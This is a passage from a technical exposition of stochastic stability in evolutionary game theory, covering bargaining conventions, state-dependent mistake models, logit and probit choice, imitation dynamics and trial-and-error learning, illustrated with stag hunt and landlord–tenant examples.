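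With equal sample sizes, fewer mistakes are needed to make landlords give way than tenants when tenants get 0.33 or less, and the reverse is true when tenants get 0.34 or more. Leaving the division at 0.33 takes the most mistakes, and from every other division the exit that takes the fewest leads one step towards 0.33. These exits therefore form a tree rooted at 0.33 with the lowest total resistance, provided the samples are large enough that rounding to whole mistakes doesn't hide the differences.

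On a finer grid, the balance point is where the two sides lose the same proportion of their utility from a tiny concession:

1/(2x) = 1/(1 − x), so x = 1/3.

The value of x that solves this equation also maximises √x(1 − x), the product of the two sides' utilities measured from what they get if they disagree. The division that maximises this product is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash had derived from general principles about what a reasonable agreement should look like. In Young's model, the two sides reach it without knowing each other's utility. The risk-averse side gets only a third because a small concession reduces its utility by a smaller proportion than it would for a risk-neutral person with the same share, so fewer threatening demands are needed to make it concede.

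Sample sizes matter because resistance depends on the number of mistakes, which is the required share times the size of the sample. If landlords look at twice as many past demands as tenants do, the balance point moves to 1/(2x) = 2/(1 − x), and tenants get only a fifth. If tenants look at twice as many, they get half. In general, the selected division is close to the one that maximises

u(x)^a × v(1 − x)^b,

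where u and v are the two sides' utilities and a and b are their sample sizes. People who see little of the past are more easily swayed by a few unusual demands, so the better-informed side gets more.

This advantage disappears if the same people sometimes act as tenants and sometimes as landlords. Each role then contains the same mix of people, including those quickest to concede at any given share, so the balance point is an equal split.

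Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, tested how much depends on people's simple way of reasoning by letting some people predict the other side's best reply and respond to that. This sometimes gives them an advantage, but if everyone is equally well informed about the past, the Nash solution is still the unique long-run outcome. Robles (2003), in *Evolution, Bargaining, and Time Preferences*, added impatience to a version of the model and found that people's discount factors act as bargaining weights, so more patient people get more.

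### Contracts

In the demand game, a tenant who asks for too little still gets a deal. *Conventional Contracts* (Young, 1998) considers agreements in which both sides must name exactly the same terms, as in the earlier example of property in marriage. If they name different contracts, they get nothing, even if the two proposals together asked for less than was available.

This changes which mistakes are most effective. Suppose the conventional contract gives tenants x, and some landlords propose a different one by mistake. A tenant can no longer concede a hundredth and be sure of a deal, because most landlords still propose the old contract. If the new contract has utility w for tenants, they switch only if they see it in at least a share √x/(√x + w) of their sample. This share is smallest when w is as large as possible, so the fewest mistakes are needed when landlords propose the contract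 tenants like best.

How easily a side gives up a contract now depends on what fraction of its highest possible utility it already gets. The highest utility is about 1 for both sides here, so they balance when the tenants' share x satisfies √x = 1 − x. Tenants then get about 38 per cent of the crop, and both sides get about 62 per cent of their maximum utility. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the division that gives both sides the same fraction of their maximum utility and makes that fraction as large as possible. Young proved that the selected contract approaches this solution as the possible contracts fill out a convex set of payoffs.

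Tenants therefore get 33 per cent under one rule and 38 per cent under the other, even though the crop and the people are the same. Young noted that the outcome is sensitive to how one models a single encounter, but conjectured that evolution would favour fairly central divisions in a wide range of models. The contract convention is also harder to displace, since this takes mistaken proposals in about 38 per cent of a sample. In the demand game with demands in hundredths, mistakes in 1.5 per cent are enough, and the percentage is lower still on a finer grid.

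When there are only a few contracts to choose from, the selected one need not give the worse-off side the highest possible fraction of its maximum, but it can't fall far short. For two sides, let w⁺ be the highest fraction that any contract guarantees to both. Then look at the contracts that give one side its maximum. For each side, find the lowest fraction that such a contract leaves the other, and let w⁻ be the larger of these two numbers. Young proved that the selected contract gives the worse-off side at least

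(w⁺ − β)/(1 + β), where β = w⁻(1 − (w⁺)²) / ((1 + w⁻)(w⁺ + w⁻)).

In the marriage example, joint ownership gives each spouse 3 out of a possible 5, so w⁺ is 0.6. Sole ownership leaves the other spouse 1 out of 5, so w⁻ is 0.2. The bound is about 0.41, which rules out both kinds of sole ownership without comparing trees.

Risk dominance can fail even in these simple games. Young gives an example in which a contract worth 6 to each side is selected, although one worth 4 to the first side and 10 to the second is risk dominant. If these were the only two contracts, the unequal one would be selected because its payoffs have the larger product, 40 rather than 36. The example adds a third contract, worth 20 to the first side and 1 to the second. This contract is too lopsided to last, but the first side will abandon its current contract for the chance of 20 more readily when it gets 4 than when it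 gets 6. As a result, the least-resistance tree for the equal contract has a total resistance of 0.310 of a sample, against 0.322 for the contract worth 4 and 10.

The selected contract is never worse for both sides than another, but it may be worse for one side and no better for the other. In another of Young's examples, the contracts are worth (23, 13), (23, 12), (40, 1) and (1, 20), and the first two are both stochastically stable. The second side's extra 1 under the first contract has no effect because, under either of these contracts, the prospect of 40 draws the first side away more easily than the prospect of 20 draws the second.

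These results do not require people to err independently. A speech or a news story may change many minds at once. Young considered ideas that each sway the same small number of people on one side. If each idea sways ten people, every change of convention takes about a tenth as many ideas as individual mistakes, and the ranking of the conventions stays the same.

A more doubtful assumption is that landlords are as likely to propose the tenants' favourite contract by mistake as their own. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* compares models and finds that if people depart from convention only to ask for something better for themselves, the Nash solution is selected in the contract game as well.

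## Does the answer depend on how mistakes arise?

In the contract game, the selected division depended on which mistakes people made. Bergin and Lipman (1996) proved in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* that if the probability of a mistake can vary freely from state to state, small mistakes can produce any long-run outcome that was possible without mistakes.

### When mistake rates vary freely

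Their example is a coordination game with two strategies.

| A player's payoff | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plays 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Plays 2 | 4 | 6 |

Players earn more when everyone plays action 1 (all 1) than when everyone plays action 2 (all 2). But a player who deviates alone loses 4 at all 1 and 6 at all 2, so all 2 is risk dominant. In each period, every player chooses a best reply to what the others did in the previous period. With 100 players, 40 mistakes are enough to move the population from all 1 to all 2, but moving it back takes 61. So if every mistake has the same small probability ε, the population spends nearly all its time at all 2.

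Suppose that mistakes have probability ε^a when fewer than 40 people play 2, and ε otherwise. Bergin and Lipman suggest that a might exceed 1 because everyone at all 1 earns the highest payoff in the game and has little reason to experiment, whereas people at all 2 may experiment in the hope of reaching something better. The probability of leaving all 1 now shrinks like ε^(40a), while that of leaving all 2 still shrinks like ε⁶¹. Once a exceeds 61/40, or 1.525, all 1 is harder to leave and the prediction switches from all 2 to all 1. In larger populations, leaving all 1 takes close to 40 per cent of the players and leaving all 2 takes close to 60 per cent, so the threshold for a approaches 3/2.

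The exponent a can change the limit because, as ε shrinks, it makes mistakes at one equilibrium ever rarer relative to mistakes at the other. With a = 1.6, they are 16 times rarer when ε is 0.01 and 250 times rarer when ε is 0.0001. A constant multiple would leave the limit unchanged, for the same reason as in Young's theorem. If mistakes near all 1 had probability ε/1000, the population would still spend most of its time at all 2 once ε fell below about two in a million.

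The general theorem covers any finite unperturbed process and nearly any way of adding mistakes to it. The mistakes must make every state reachable, the process must change continuously as the mistake rates go to zero, and the moves out of a state must depend only on that state's own rate. Under these conditions, Bergin and Lipman show that suitable mistake rates, all tending to zero, can divide the population's long-run time among the recurrent classes in any proportions.

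Suppose there are two equilibria, and their mistake rates add up to a small fixed number. The population never leaves an equilibrium where the mistake rate is zero, so in the long run it spends all its time there. As the total shifts gradually from one equilibrium to the other, the shares of time change continuously between these two extremes, so every division of time occurs for some pair of rates. With more classes, Bergin and Lipman use a fixed-point theorem to show the same thing.

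Mistakes still rule out any state that the unperturbed process would leave for good, such as the mixed equilibrium in the stag hunt. But they no longer determine which strict equilibrium is selected, which was the reason for introducing them. Bergin and Lipman called for a model of what mistakes are and why people make them, rather than concluding that the method is futile. They pointed out that theorists usually describe mistakes as experiments, and that how often people experiment probably depends on their earnings and experience.

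### The cost of a mistake

An obvious candidate is to let the probability of a mistake depend on how much payoff it sacrifices. Suppose that someone who switches to the worse strategy loses d. Sandholm defines the cost of this mistake as the rate at which its probability vanishes with the noise level η:

κ(d) = −lim η log(probability of the mistake), as η tends to zero.

The probability is then roughly exp(−κ(d)/η). The costs of successive mistakes add up in the same way as resistances. Three rules are common:

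- **Uniform mistakes.** Write the mistake probability ε as exp(−1/η). Every mistake then costs 1, whatever the person loses.
- **Logit choice.** The worse strategy has probability 1/(1 + exp(d/η)), which is close to exp(−d/η) when η is small. The cost is d.
- **Probit choice.** A normally distributed disturbance with variance η affects each payoff independently, and the person picks the strategy that then looks better. The difference between two disturbances has variance 2η, so it exceeds d with a probability of roughly exp(−d²/(4η)). The cost is d²/4.

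Suppose hunters in the original stag hunt follow logit choice with η = 0.25. When everyone else hunts hare, a hunter who switches to stag loses 2, and this happens about once in 3,000 choices. When everyone else hunts stag, a hunter who switches to hare loses 1, and this happens about once in 56 choices.

We can find which equilibrium a rule selects by equating the flows in each direction between neighbouring states, as in the calculation for 100 hunters. Let D(x) be Stag's payoff minus Hare's when a share x of the population plays Stag. The ratio of time spent in a state to time spent with one fewer stag hunter is the probability of choosing Stag divided by the probability of choosing Hare, times a factor that depends on how many hunters could switch. Where Stag is worse, choosing it is a mistake, so the ratio of probabilities is about exp(−κ(−D)/η). Where Stag is better, choosing Hare is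 the mistake, and the ratio is about exp(κ(D)/η).

Multiplying these ratios from all Hare up to x adds the exponents together. In a population of N hunters, the sum is close to N/η times

I(x) = ∫₀ˣ k(D(y)) dy,

where k(D) is κ(D) if D is positive and −κ(−D) if D is negative. Sandholm calls I the ordinal potential. The share of time near x is roughly

exp(N[I(x) − max I]/η),

so when the noise is weak and the population large, nearly all the time goes to the states where I is highest. The counting factors don't matter, because they do not grow as η shrinks. Sandholm also proves that the answer is the same whether η goes to zero before N goes to infinity or afterwards.

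In a coordination game, the function I starts at 0, falls until the border between the basins, and then rises. All Stag is therefore stochastically stable if I(1) is positive, and all Hare is if I(1) is negative.

### A stag hunt that divides the rules

Such rules all select the risk-dominant equilibrium when hunters meet in random pairs, because D(x) is then a straight line and the loss from a mistake depends only on the distance from the border, in the same way on both sides. The risk-dominant equilibrium has the longer basin, which contains every loss found in the shorter one and some larger ones, so it is harder to leave under any rule of this kind.

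Sandholm bends the line by letting Stag pay sx² while Hare still pays 2. This would happen, for example, if a hunter needed two randomly chosen partners, both hunting stag, to win a prize of s. The border is now at x = √(2/s), and the values of I(1) are

- 1 − 2√(2/s) for uniform mistakes,
- s/3 − 2 for logit choice,
- s²/20 − s/3 + 1 − (16/15)√(2/s) for probit choice.

| s | Hare's basin | I(1), uniform | I(1), logit | I(1), probit | Rules that select Stag |
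|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | −0.26 | −0.33 | −0.09 | None |
| 5.75 | 59% | −0.18 | −0.08 | 0.11 | Probit |
| 7 | 53% | −0.07 | 0.33 | 0.55 | Probit and logit |
| 8.5 | 49% | 0.03 | 0.83 | 1.26 | All three |

The stochastically stable equilibrium switches to Stag at s ≈ 5.37 under probit choice, at 6 under logit choice and at 8 under uniform mistakes. Raising s shortens Hare's basin slowly but quickly increases what hunters lose by abandoning Stag. At s = 7, a hunter who errs in Hare's basin loses at most 2, while the first hunter to leave all Stag loses 5. Under uniform mistakes, only the number of hunters who must err matters, and at s = 7 leaving Hare still takes more mistakes than leaving Stag.

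The disagreement occurs at ordinary noise levels, not only in the limit. Sandholm calculated the stationary distribution for 100 hunters at s = 7. When a revising hunter picks at random with probability 0.10, the population spends nearly all its time in states where at least 88 hunters choose Hare. Under logit choice with η = 0.25, it spends virtually all its time in the state where all 100 choose Stag.

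We can predict a stochastically stable equilibrium without knowing the rule if one strategy is stochastically dominant. This means that, for every a ≥ 0, the set of population shares at which it beats the other strategy by more than a is at least as large as the set at which the other beats it by more than a. Sandholm proved that stochastic dominance is necessary and sufficient for a strategy's equilibrium to be stochastically stable under every noisy best-reply rule whose cost never falls as the loss grows. If the dominant strategy's set is also strictly larger at a = 0, its equilibrium is the only stable one. Risk dominance uses only the comparison at a = 0.

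In the bent stag hunt, Hare passes this test up to s = 4, and Stag passes it from s = 8. Between those values, the prediction depends on the rule for mistakes. At s = 5, for example, the three common rules all select Hare, but a rule in which a mistake's resistance rises with the fourth power of the loss would select Stag.

### Rules that treat the strategies alike

All of these rules share a symmetry that Bergin and Lipman's example lacks. In their example, the mistake rate depends on the population's current state, so two mistakes that lose the same amount may have very different probabilities. In 2003 Lawrence Blume studied rules in which the odds of choosing one strategy over another depend only on the payoff difference, and in which exchanging the names of the strategies reverses the odds. With two strategies, random pairs and a large population, this symmetry is enough to ensure that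 the risk-dominant equilibrium is selected. Predicting which equilibrium is selected therefore doesn't require detailed knowledge of mistakes, provided that a strategy's label has no effect on how often people choose it by mistake.

*Building Stable Conventions* (Newton, 2018) extends this to populations in which people interact only with certain others and do not all follow the same rule. A hare hunter with h neighbours who hunt hare and g who hunt stag loses 2h − g by switching to Stag. In the mirror-image situation, a stag hunter with h neighbours who hunt stag and g who hunt hare loses h − 2g by switching to Hare. The first loss is always larger, so a hunter who is less likely to make a switch that loses more will never abandon Hare more readily than Stag in mirror-image situations.

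The hunter is also no less likely to switch to Hare when more neighbours play it. Newton calls a rule with these properties asymmetric towards Hare, and builds on Marcin Peski's 2010 theorem that all Hare is then stochastically stable on any network. Newton shows that the condition can be checked person by person, because if each hunter's rule is asymmetric towards Hare, so is the behaviour of the whole population. Some hunters may make uniform mistakes while others use logit or probit choice, one hunter may alternate between rules, and they may revise separately or at the same time. All Hare remains stochastically stable in each case, although the theorem does not rule out other stable states.

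The theorem requires each person's payoff to be a sum over separate partners, so it does not contradict the bent stag hunt. It also does not cover a population that mixes selfish hunters with generous ones, who care only about their partner's catch. If the partner is equally likely to choose either animal, a generous hunter does better to hunt stag, because the partner then gets 2 or 3 instead of 2 or 0. Newton's condition for all Hare therefore fails for generous hunters.

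### Logit choice and potential games

Logit choice gives an exact answer in a large class of games with any number of strategies. A potential game has a single function V of everyone's strategies such that, whenever one person switches, V changes by exactly as much as that person's payoff. If people revise one at a time, the probability of moving from one profile of strategies to another, divided by the probability of moving back, is

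exp((change in the person's payoff)/η) = exp((change in V)/η).

Weights proportional to exp(V/η) therefore balance the probability flow between every pair of neighbouring profiles, so they form the stationary distribution at any noise level, and there is no need to count paths or trees to find it. As η tends to zero, the share of time the population spends where V is highest approaches one.

Blume introduced this approach to the study of games in 1993. In the stag hunt on a network, V is 2 for every pair of neighbours who both hunt hare, 1 for every pair who both hunt stag and 0 for every other pair. All Hare therefore maximises V on any connected network. Ten hunters on a ring form ten pairs of neighbours, so V is 20 at all Hare and 10 at all Stag. Even with η as high as 2, they spend exp(5), or about 150, times as long at all Hare as at all Stag.

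For a two-strategy game in a large population, the logit version of Sandholm's I plays the role of V. The method is also fragile because, as Sandholm notes, the only games with many strategies known to balance in this way are potential games with logit choice or an imitative version of it. For most other combinations of games and rules, nobody has an explicit formula for the stationary distribution.

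### Paying to avoid mistakes

In the rules described so far, the probability of a mistake is simply given. Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull proposed in 2002 to derive it from a choice. Their players can make mistakes less likely through effort, and they make more effort when more is at stake. According to Newton's (2008) summary in *Coalitional stochastic stability*, under certain conditions on the effort this takes, the probabilities of mistakes by different players and in different states remain of the same order of magnitude as mistakes become rare, and Young's predictions for uniform mistakes hold again.

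A small example shows what these conditions do. Suppose a mistake loses d, and a person chooses its probability p to minimise

pd + ηc(p),

where ηc(p) is the cost of control. If c(p) = −log p, the best choice is p = η/d. Hunters then err half as often at all Hare, where they lose twice as much, as at all Stag. The ratio stays at one half however small η becomes, and constant multiples make no difference to the limit.

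The ratio is not constant under every control cost. Sandholm and Staudigl point out that logit choice also results from control costs, if c is an entropy function. For two strategies this function is p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), and minimising gives exactly the logit probability. The mistake that loses more payoff then becomes infinitely rarer than the other as η shrinks. Van Damme and Weibull's model therefore addresses the complaint that nobody had explained the mistakes. But its prediction can depend on how fast the effort of control rises as p approaches zero, which is hardly easier to observe than the mistakes themselves.

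### More than two strategies

With two strategies, there is only one road from one equilibrium to the other. With three or more, a population can make different mistakes in different orders, and the payoffs at stake change along the way. Sandholm and Staudigl therefore let the noise go to zero first and then let the population grow. In this limit, the search for the cheapest sequence of mistakes becomes a continuous control problem. Under logit choice the cost of a path, per member of the population, is

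∫ Σⱼ (rate at which strategy j gains users) × (best available payoff − payoff of j) dt,

where only strategies with growing shares count. Once one has the cheapest path between each pair of equilibria, the tree method works as before. Their main theorem leaves out uniform mistakes, because it requires the cost to vary continuously with payoffs, and the cost of a uniform mistake jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a strategy stops being best.

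Logit choice reverses the result in the earlier game with strategies A, B and C. Uniform mistakes selected all B there, because the population could move from C to B with fewer mistakes if some players mistakenly chose A. Under logit choice, mistaken choices of A are much less likely than mistaken choices of B, because they lose much more payoff.

| Move | Share who must err | Loss per mistake | Cost per head |
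|---|---|---|---|
| C to B, by choosing B | 60% | Falls from 3 to 0 | 0.90 |
| C to B, by choosing A | 37.5% | Falls from 8 to 2.75 | 2.02 |
| B to C, by choosing C | 40% | Falls from 2 to 0 | 0.40 |
| A to B, by choosing B | 12.5% | Falls from 1 to 0 | 0.06 |

The tree that goes from A to B and from B to C has a total resistance of about 0.46. Any tree with a root other than C must include a transition out of C, which has a resistance of at least 0.90. All C is therefore stochastically stable, and it is also the equilibrium with the highest payoff.

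Logit choice also removes the effect of the dominated strategy D, which made all Stag stable in the population of 100 hunters. One hunter choosing D by mistake was enough for the population to leave all Hare, but that hunter loses 602. The population can leave all Hare through ordinary mistakes with a total loss of about 67, so D doesn't make leaving easier. Leaving all Stag still requires a total loss of only about 17, so all Hare is the prediction again.

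### Mistakes made on purpose

Suresh Naidu, Sung-Ha Hwang and Samuel Bowles raised a different objection. When mistakes are random in contract games, the people whose mistakes overturn a convention are usually those who lose from the change. If the convention gives a landlord 5 and a tenant 1, and the alternative gives each of them 3, as in the marriage example, the easiest way to reach the equal contract is for landlords to propose it by mistake. Historically, though, challenges to unequal customs have typically come from the people who were worse off under them.

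*Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2017) allows mistakes to favor a person's own group. A person departs from the best reply with probability ε to propose the contract their group prefers, and with probability ε^ι to propose the other one. When ι = 1, the mistakes are uniform. When ι is large, people almost never err against their group's interest.

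Suppose there are 100 landlords and 100 tenants, ι = 1, and everyone is equally likely to meet each member of the other group. As in the marriage example, mistakes by 25 landlords can overturn the unequal contract, while it takes mistakes by 38 tenants to overturn the equal one, so the equal contract is stable. If people only err in their own group's favour, it takes 63 tenants to overturn the unequal contract and 75 landlords to overturn the equal one. The equal contract is still stable, but each change is now caused by the group that gains from it.

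Having more tenants can reverse this. With 200 tenants, it takes 125 rebels to persuade the landlords, because landlords respond to the share of tenants who rebel, not the number. It still takes only 75 landlords to persuade the tenants, so the unequal contract is stable even though it is not risk dominant. With these payoffs, the unequal contract is stable if ι exceeds 3 and there are more than 1.2 tenants per landlord. Hwang and colleagues prove that such thresholds exist whenever the equal contract is risk dominant.

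The poor are at a disadvantage here because a large group is less likely than a small one to have, say, 60 per cent of its members deviate at the same time. Free-riding and laws that favour the rich play no part. In the model, a large group does as badly as one whose members rarely deviate. But the disadvantage depends on the assumption that people deviate independently, and people organise strikes and protest movements partly so that they will deviate together. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real collective action is probably correlated, and treat independence as a benchmark.

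They also do not derive the direction of the mistakes from anything more basic, though they cite laboratory games in which people deviated more often from conventions they disliked. For mistakes to have this direction, people who only ever reply to the recent past would have to know that a different convention, once established, would suit them better. Newton (2008) finds such foresight hard to reconcile with the rest of the model.

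### Mistakes made together

Newton instead lets people deviate jointly when every member of the group gains immediately. Two hare hunters who agree to try for a stag each get 3 instead of 2 that same day, so they need no foresight. Newton assumes that such agreements are rare, that larger groups agree less often than smaller ones, and that individual mistakes are rarer than any agreement.

In a two-player game with two strategies and two strict equilibria, this means that an equilibrium that is better for both players is the only stochastically stable one, even if the other is risk dominant. Risk dominance now decides only when the players disagree about which equilibrium is better. Hunters would therefore all end up playing Stag.

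The conclusion does not require agreements to be infinitely more common than mistakes. Suppose pairs of hunters play by Young's rule, a hunter makes a mistake with probability ε, and a pair agrees to switch to Stag with probability ε^λ. Leaving Hare takes joint switches in two thirds of a sample, and leaving Stag takes mistakes in one third of it. All Stag is therefore harder to leave than all Hare if λ is below one half. For instance, if hunters make one mistake in 10,000 choices, pairs would have to agree to switch with a probability above 1 in 100.

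With three players, however, agreements can destroy a good outcome, depending on which coalitions form most easily. In one of Newton's examples, everyone starts with a payoff of 4. Two players can agree on a change that gives them 5 each and leaves the third with nothing. The third then responds, and everyone ends up with 3. Two players are enough to leave 4, but all three would have to agree to return. If larger agreements are much rarer than smaller ones, the population therefore spends nearly all its time at 3.

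### Attitudes to risk

People may also differ from the standard model in what they regard as a mistake. The hunters so far compare average payoffs, although Hare is certain and Stag is a gamble on the partner. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replace the average payoff of a random prize R with

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

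where E stands for the average. For small β this is close to the average plus β/2 times the variance. Hunters with a positive β like risk, those with a negative β dislike it, and β = 0 gives the standard model.

In the original stag hunt, these hunters prefer Stag once the share who play it exceeds

(e^(2β) − 1)/(e^(3β) − 1).

The share of stag hunters needed to make Stag as good a choice as Hare is two thirds when β is close to zero, and it falls as β rises. Under uniform mistakes, the prediction changes from all Hare to all Stag when this share reaches one half, at β ≈ 0.48, where hunters value an even chance of 3 or nothing as much as a certain 2. Under logit choice, the change comes later, at β ≈ 0.72. Aversion to risk favors Hare instead. If a shared stag is worth 5, hunters who compare averages end up at all Stag, but under uniform mistakes a β below about −0.16 returns the prediction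 to all Hare.

Mohammadi and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in all symmetric two-strategy games where one equilibrium has the higher payoff and the other equilibrium's strategy has the better worst case. Large populations settle on the higher-payoff equilibrium when β is above a single threshold and on the other when β is below it, under both uniform mistakes and logit choice. If one equilibrium is better on both counts, it is stochastically stable whatever people's attitude to risk, even when two populations with different attitudes play each other. If neither is better on both counts, the two-population case under logit choice remains unsolved.

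## What happens when agents imitate, experiment or learn by trial and error?

In the models so far, people usually choose a best reply, and a mistake is any other choice. Many people and learning algorithms follow simpler rules, copying whoever is doing well or repeating whatever has worked for them. The method for finding stochastically stable states still applies, but a different rule can change both the resting places of the error-free process and the resistances between them.

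When agents imitate each other, every state in which they all use the same strategy is a rest point, because there is no other strategy to copy. This is true even if the state is not an equilibrium, as when everyone cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Lucky meetings

Kandori, Mailath and Rob's original rule was already a form of imitation, and it selected the risk-dominant equilibrium. In 1996 Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo kept the imitation but changed how players earn their payoffs. A player's payoff had been the average over meetings with everyone else, but in their model players meet in random pairs and only those meetings count. Players who revise their strategy then copy the one whose users earned the most on average.

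Suppose 100 hunters all play Hare and two of them try Stag by mistake. These two meet each other with probability 1/99. If they do, they earn 3 each while everyone else earns 2, so all the others may copy Stag. Under best reply, the switch from all Hare to all Stag took 67 mistakes. The meeting adds nothing to the resistance, because its probability does not shrink with ε.

Luck in matching helps Hare much less. Hare hunters earn 2 whomever they meet, so Hare can catch up with Stag only if Stag's average payoff falls from 3 to 2. This takes 25 hare hunters, even if each of them meets a stag hunter, who then gets nothing. The resistance is therefore 2 for leaving all Hare and 25 for leaving all Stag, so all Stag is stochastically stable. In larger populations the first resistance stays at 2 and the second grows, so this kind of imitation selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

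The argument relies on people judging a strategy by very few meetings. Suppose each hunter has ten random meetings before revising their strategy. The two stag hunters must meet each other at least seven times for their average payoff to exceed 2. The probability of this is about one in 800 billion. Two mistakes are still enough, so the prediction is unchanged, but only because the theory lets the probability of a mistake become far smaller than that.

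### A small chain over uniform states

Under some imitation rules, a single mistake is enough to move a population out of a uniform state, where everyone uses the same strategy. One such rule is the Moran process from biology. In each period, a randomly chosen person drops their strategy and copies somebody, chosen with probability proportional to payoff. A new strategy with only one user usually dies out, but with luck it spreads to everyone. If one mistake can upset every uniform state, counting mistakes does not show which of these states are stochastically stable.

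Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) showed in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* how to find the limiting shares of time in such cases:

1. For each pair of strategies i and j, find the probability that one person in a population of i-players switches to j by mistake. Write it as μᵢⱼε.
2. Find the probability ρᵢⱼ that j then takes over the whole population if nobody makes another mistake.
3. Treat μᵢⱼρᵢⱼ as the probability of moving from all i to all j, and calculate the stationary distribution of this small chain.

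If that distribution is unique, the long-run shares of time the population spends in each state converge to it as ε tends to zero. The reduction works because the population almost always becomes uniform again before the next mistake. The share of time with two strategies in use is of order ε, and the share with three or more is smaller still. For three strategies and 50 people, the full chain has 1,326 states and the reduced chain has three. McAvoy (2015) gave another proof in a comment on the paper and extended the result to some processes that cannot get from every state to every other.

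In the stag hunt, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, so under the Moran process nobody ever copies them, and one mistake cannot move the population away from all Hare. A lone hare hunter among nine stag hunters takes over the population about 12 per cent of the time. As mistakes become rarer, the share of time the population spends at all Hare therefore approaches one, even if a shared stag is worth 100.

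This extreme result depends on a lone stag hunter earning exactly zero. If every hunter also receives a daily ration worth 1, a lone stag hunter could be copied. With ten hunters and equally likely mistakes, the limiting shares are then about 95 per cent for all Hare and 5 per cent for all Stag. Adding the same amount to every payoff made no difference under best reply, but it matters here because the Moran process depends on payoff ratios.

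Fudenberg and Imhof's example has three strict equilibria, with payoffs of 1, 2.5 and 4 for every player. They first made all mistakes equally likely, then made players who use the second strategy err a hundred times less often.

| Population | Mistakes | All 1 | All 2 | All 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Equally likely | 71.6% | 6.1% | 22.3% |
| 10 | Rarer at all 2 | 10.1% | 86.7% | 3.2% |
| 50 | Equally likely | 8.2% | 0.0% | 91.8% |
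| 50 | Rarer at all 2 | 8.2% | 0.4% | 91.4% |

One mistake is enough to leave any of the three states, so predicting the shares requires knowing how often different mistakes occur relative to each other. These relative frequencies matter less in the larger population, because the probabilities of takeover differ much more there.

Fudenberg and Imhof's condition allows at most one uniform state that a single mistake cannot upset. It therefore excludes Robson and Vega-Redondo's stag hunt, where leaving either uniform state takes at least two mistakes.

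### Four moods

Imitators need to see what other people do and earn. In *Learning by Trial and Error* (2009), Young proposed a rule for players who observe only their own payoffs and may not even know that they are in a game. Each player remembers a benchmark action and a benchmark payoff, and is always in one of four moods:

- **Content.** The player repeats the benchmark action, but with probability ε experiments with another. If the experiment pays more than the benchmark, the new action and its payoff become the benchmarks. Otherwise the player goes back. If the payoff changes when the player has not experimented, the player becomes hopeful after a rise and watchful after a fall.
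- **Hopeful.** The player repeats the benchmark action. If the payoff is still above the benchmark, it becomes the new benchmark payoff and the player is content.
- **Watchful.** The player repeats the benchmark action. If the payoff is still below the benchmark, the player becomes discontent.
- **Discontent.** The player tries actions at random. After each try, the player may accept that action and its payoff as the new benchmarks and become content, and is more likely to do so if the payoff is high.

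A hopeful or watchful player becomes content again if their payoff returns to the benchmark. If the payoff instead crosses to the other side of the benchmark, a hopeful player becomes watchful and a watchful player becomes hopeful. These two moods keep players from overreacting when someone else experiments for a single period.

The rule requires players to affect each other's payoffs, but in the stag hunt a hare hunter always gets 2. This example therefore uses the variant described earlier, in which a hare hunter gets 3 when paired with a stag hunter and 2 when paired with another hare hunter. Two stag hunters still get 4 each, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing.

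Suppose Ann and Bob are both content with Stag, and Ann experiments with Hare. She gets 3 instead of 4, so she plans to go back. Bob gets nothing and becomes watchful. If Ann returns to Stag, Bob gets 4 again and is content. But if she experiments a second time in a row, Bob becomes discontent and starts choosing at random. When he picks Hare twice in a row, Ann becomes discontent too. The pair can then settle on any combination of actions, so two experiments are enough to move them away from both playing Stag.

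Two experiments are also enough to leave all Hare. When Ann tries Stag, Bob's payoff rises from 2 to 3 and he becomes hopeful. If she tries it again, 3 becomes his benchmark. Once Ann goes back to Hare, Bob gets 2, which is below his benchmark, and after this happens twice he becomes discontent.

One experiment can end a mismatch. A player who is content with Stag while the other hunts hare has a benchmark payoff of zero. Trying Hare raises the payoff to 2, so Hare becomes that player's new benchmark action. Equilibria are harder to leave because neither player can raise their payoff by experimenting alone.

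Young proved that as ε approaches zero, the share of time the players spend at pure Nash equilibria (those in which nobody randomises) approaches 100%. The theorem covers all games that have such an equilibrium and generic payoffs, meaning payoffs without special coincidences among them. It does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. In the example, both equilibria have a resistance of 2, so both keep a positive share of the time as ε approaches zero.

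### Settling where total payoff is highest

In 2012 Bary Pradelski and Young changed the rule so that it also selects among equilibria. A discontent player who has just earned u becomes content only with probability ε^F(u), where F falls as u rises. A content player whose experiment succeeds adopts the new action only with some probability, which is higher for larger gains. Experiments and acceptance thus both become rare as ε vanishes, but at different rates.

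Suppose F(u) = 0.2 − 0.04u. When both hunters are discontent, settling at all Hare has a resistance of 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24, because both must accept a payoff of 2. Settling at all Stag has a resistance of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Leaving either equilibrium still has a resistance of 2, and the remaining arrows in the two minimum-resistance trees have the same resistance. The total for the all Stag tree is therefore lower by 0.16, so only all Stag is stochastically stable.

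The same comparison explains the general theorem. Because F is a straight line, its sum over the players depends only on the sum of their payoffs. In generic games with at least one pure Nash equilibrium, the rule therefore selects the pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

However, the theorem requires F to be small, so the process favors that equilibrium only weakly at ordinary levels of experimentation. In the example, the ratio of time spent at all Hare to time spent at all Stag shrinks like ε^0.16 as ε falls. Ignoring constants, ε^0.16 is still about a third when players experiment once in a thousand periods.

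A related rule with only two moods, content and discontent, selects the combination of actions with the highest total payoff. Wang and Wu (2026) note in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* that this combination need not be an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, the rule selects mutual cooperation, which gives the players 6 in total.

### Testing a belief and replacing it

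Some games, such as rock–paper–scissors, have only mixed equilibria. Foster and Young proposed a rule in 2003 that works in these games too. Each player has a hypothesis about how the others choose and plays a nearly best reply to it. From time to time, the player collects data on what the others do. If the data are too far from the hypothesis, the player replaces the hypothesis with a new one drawn at random. Players must see each other's actions, but they need not know each other's payoffs.

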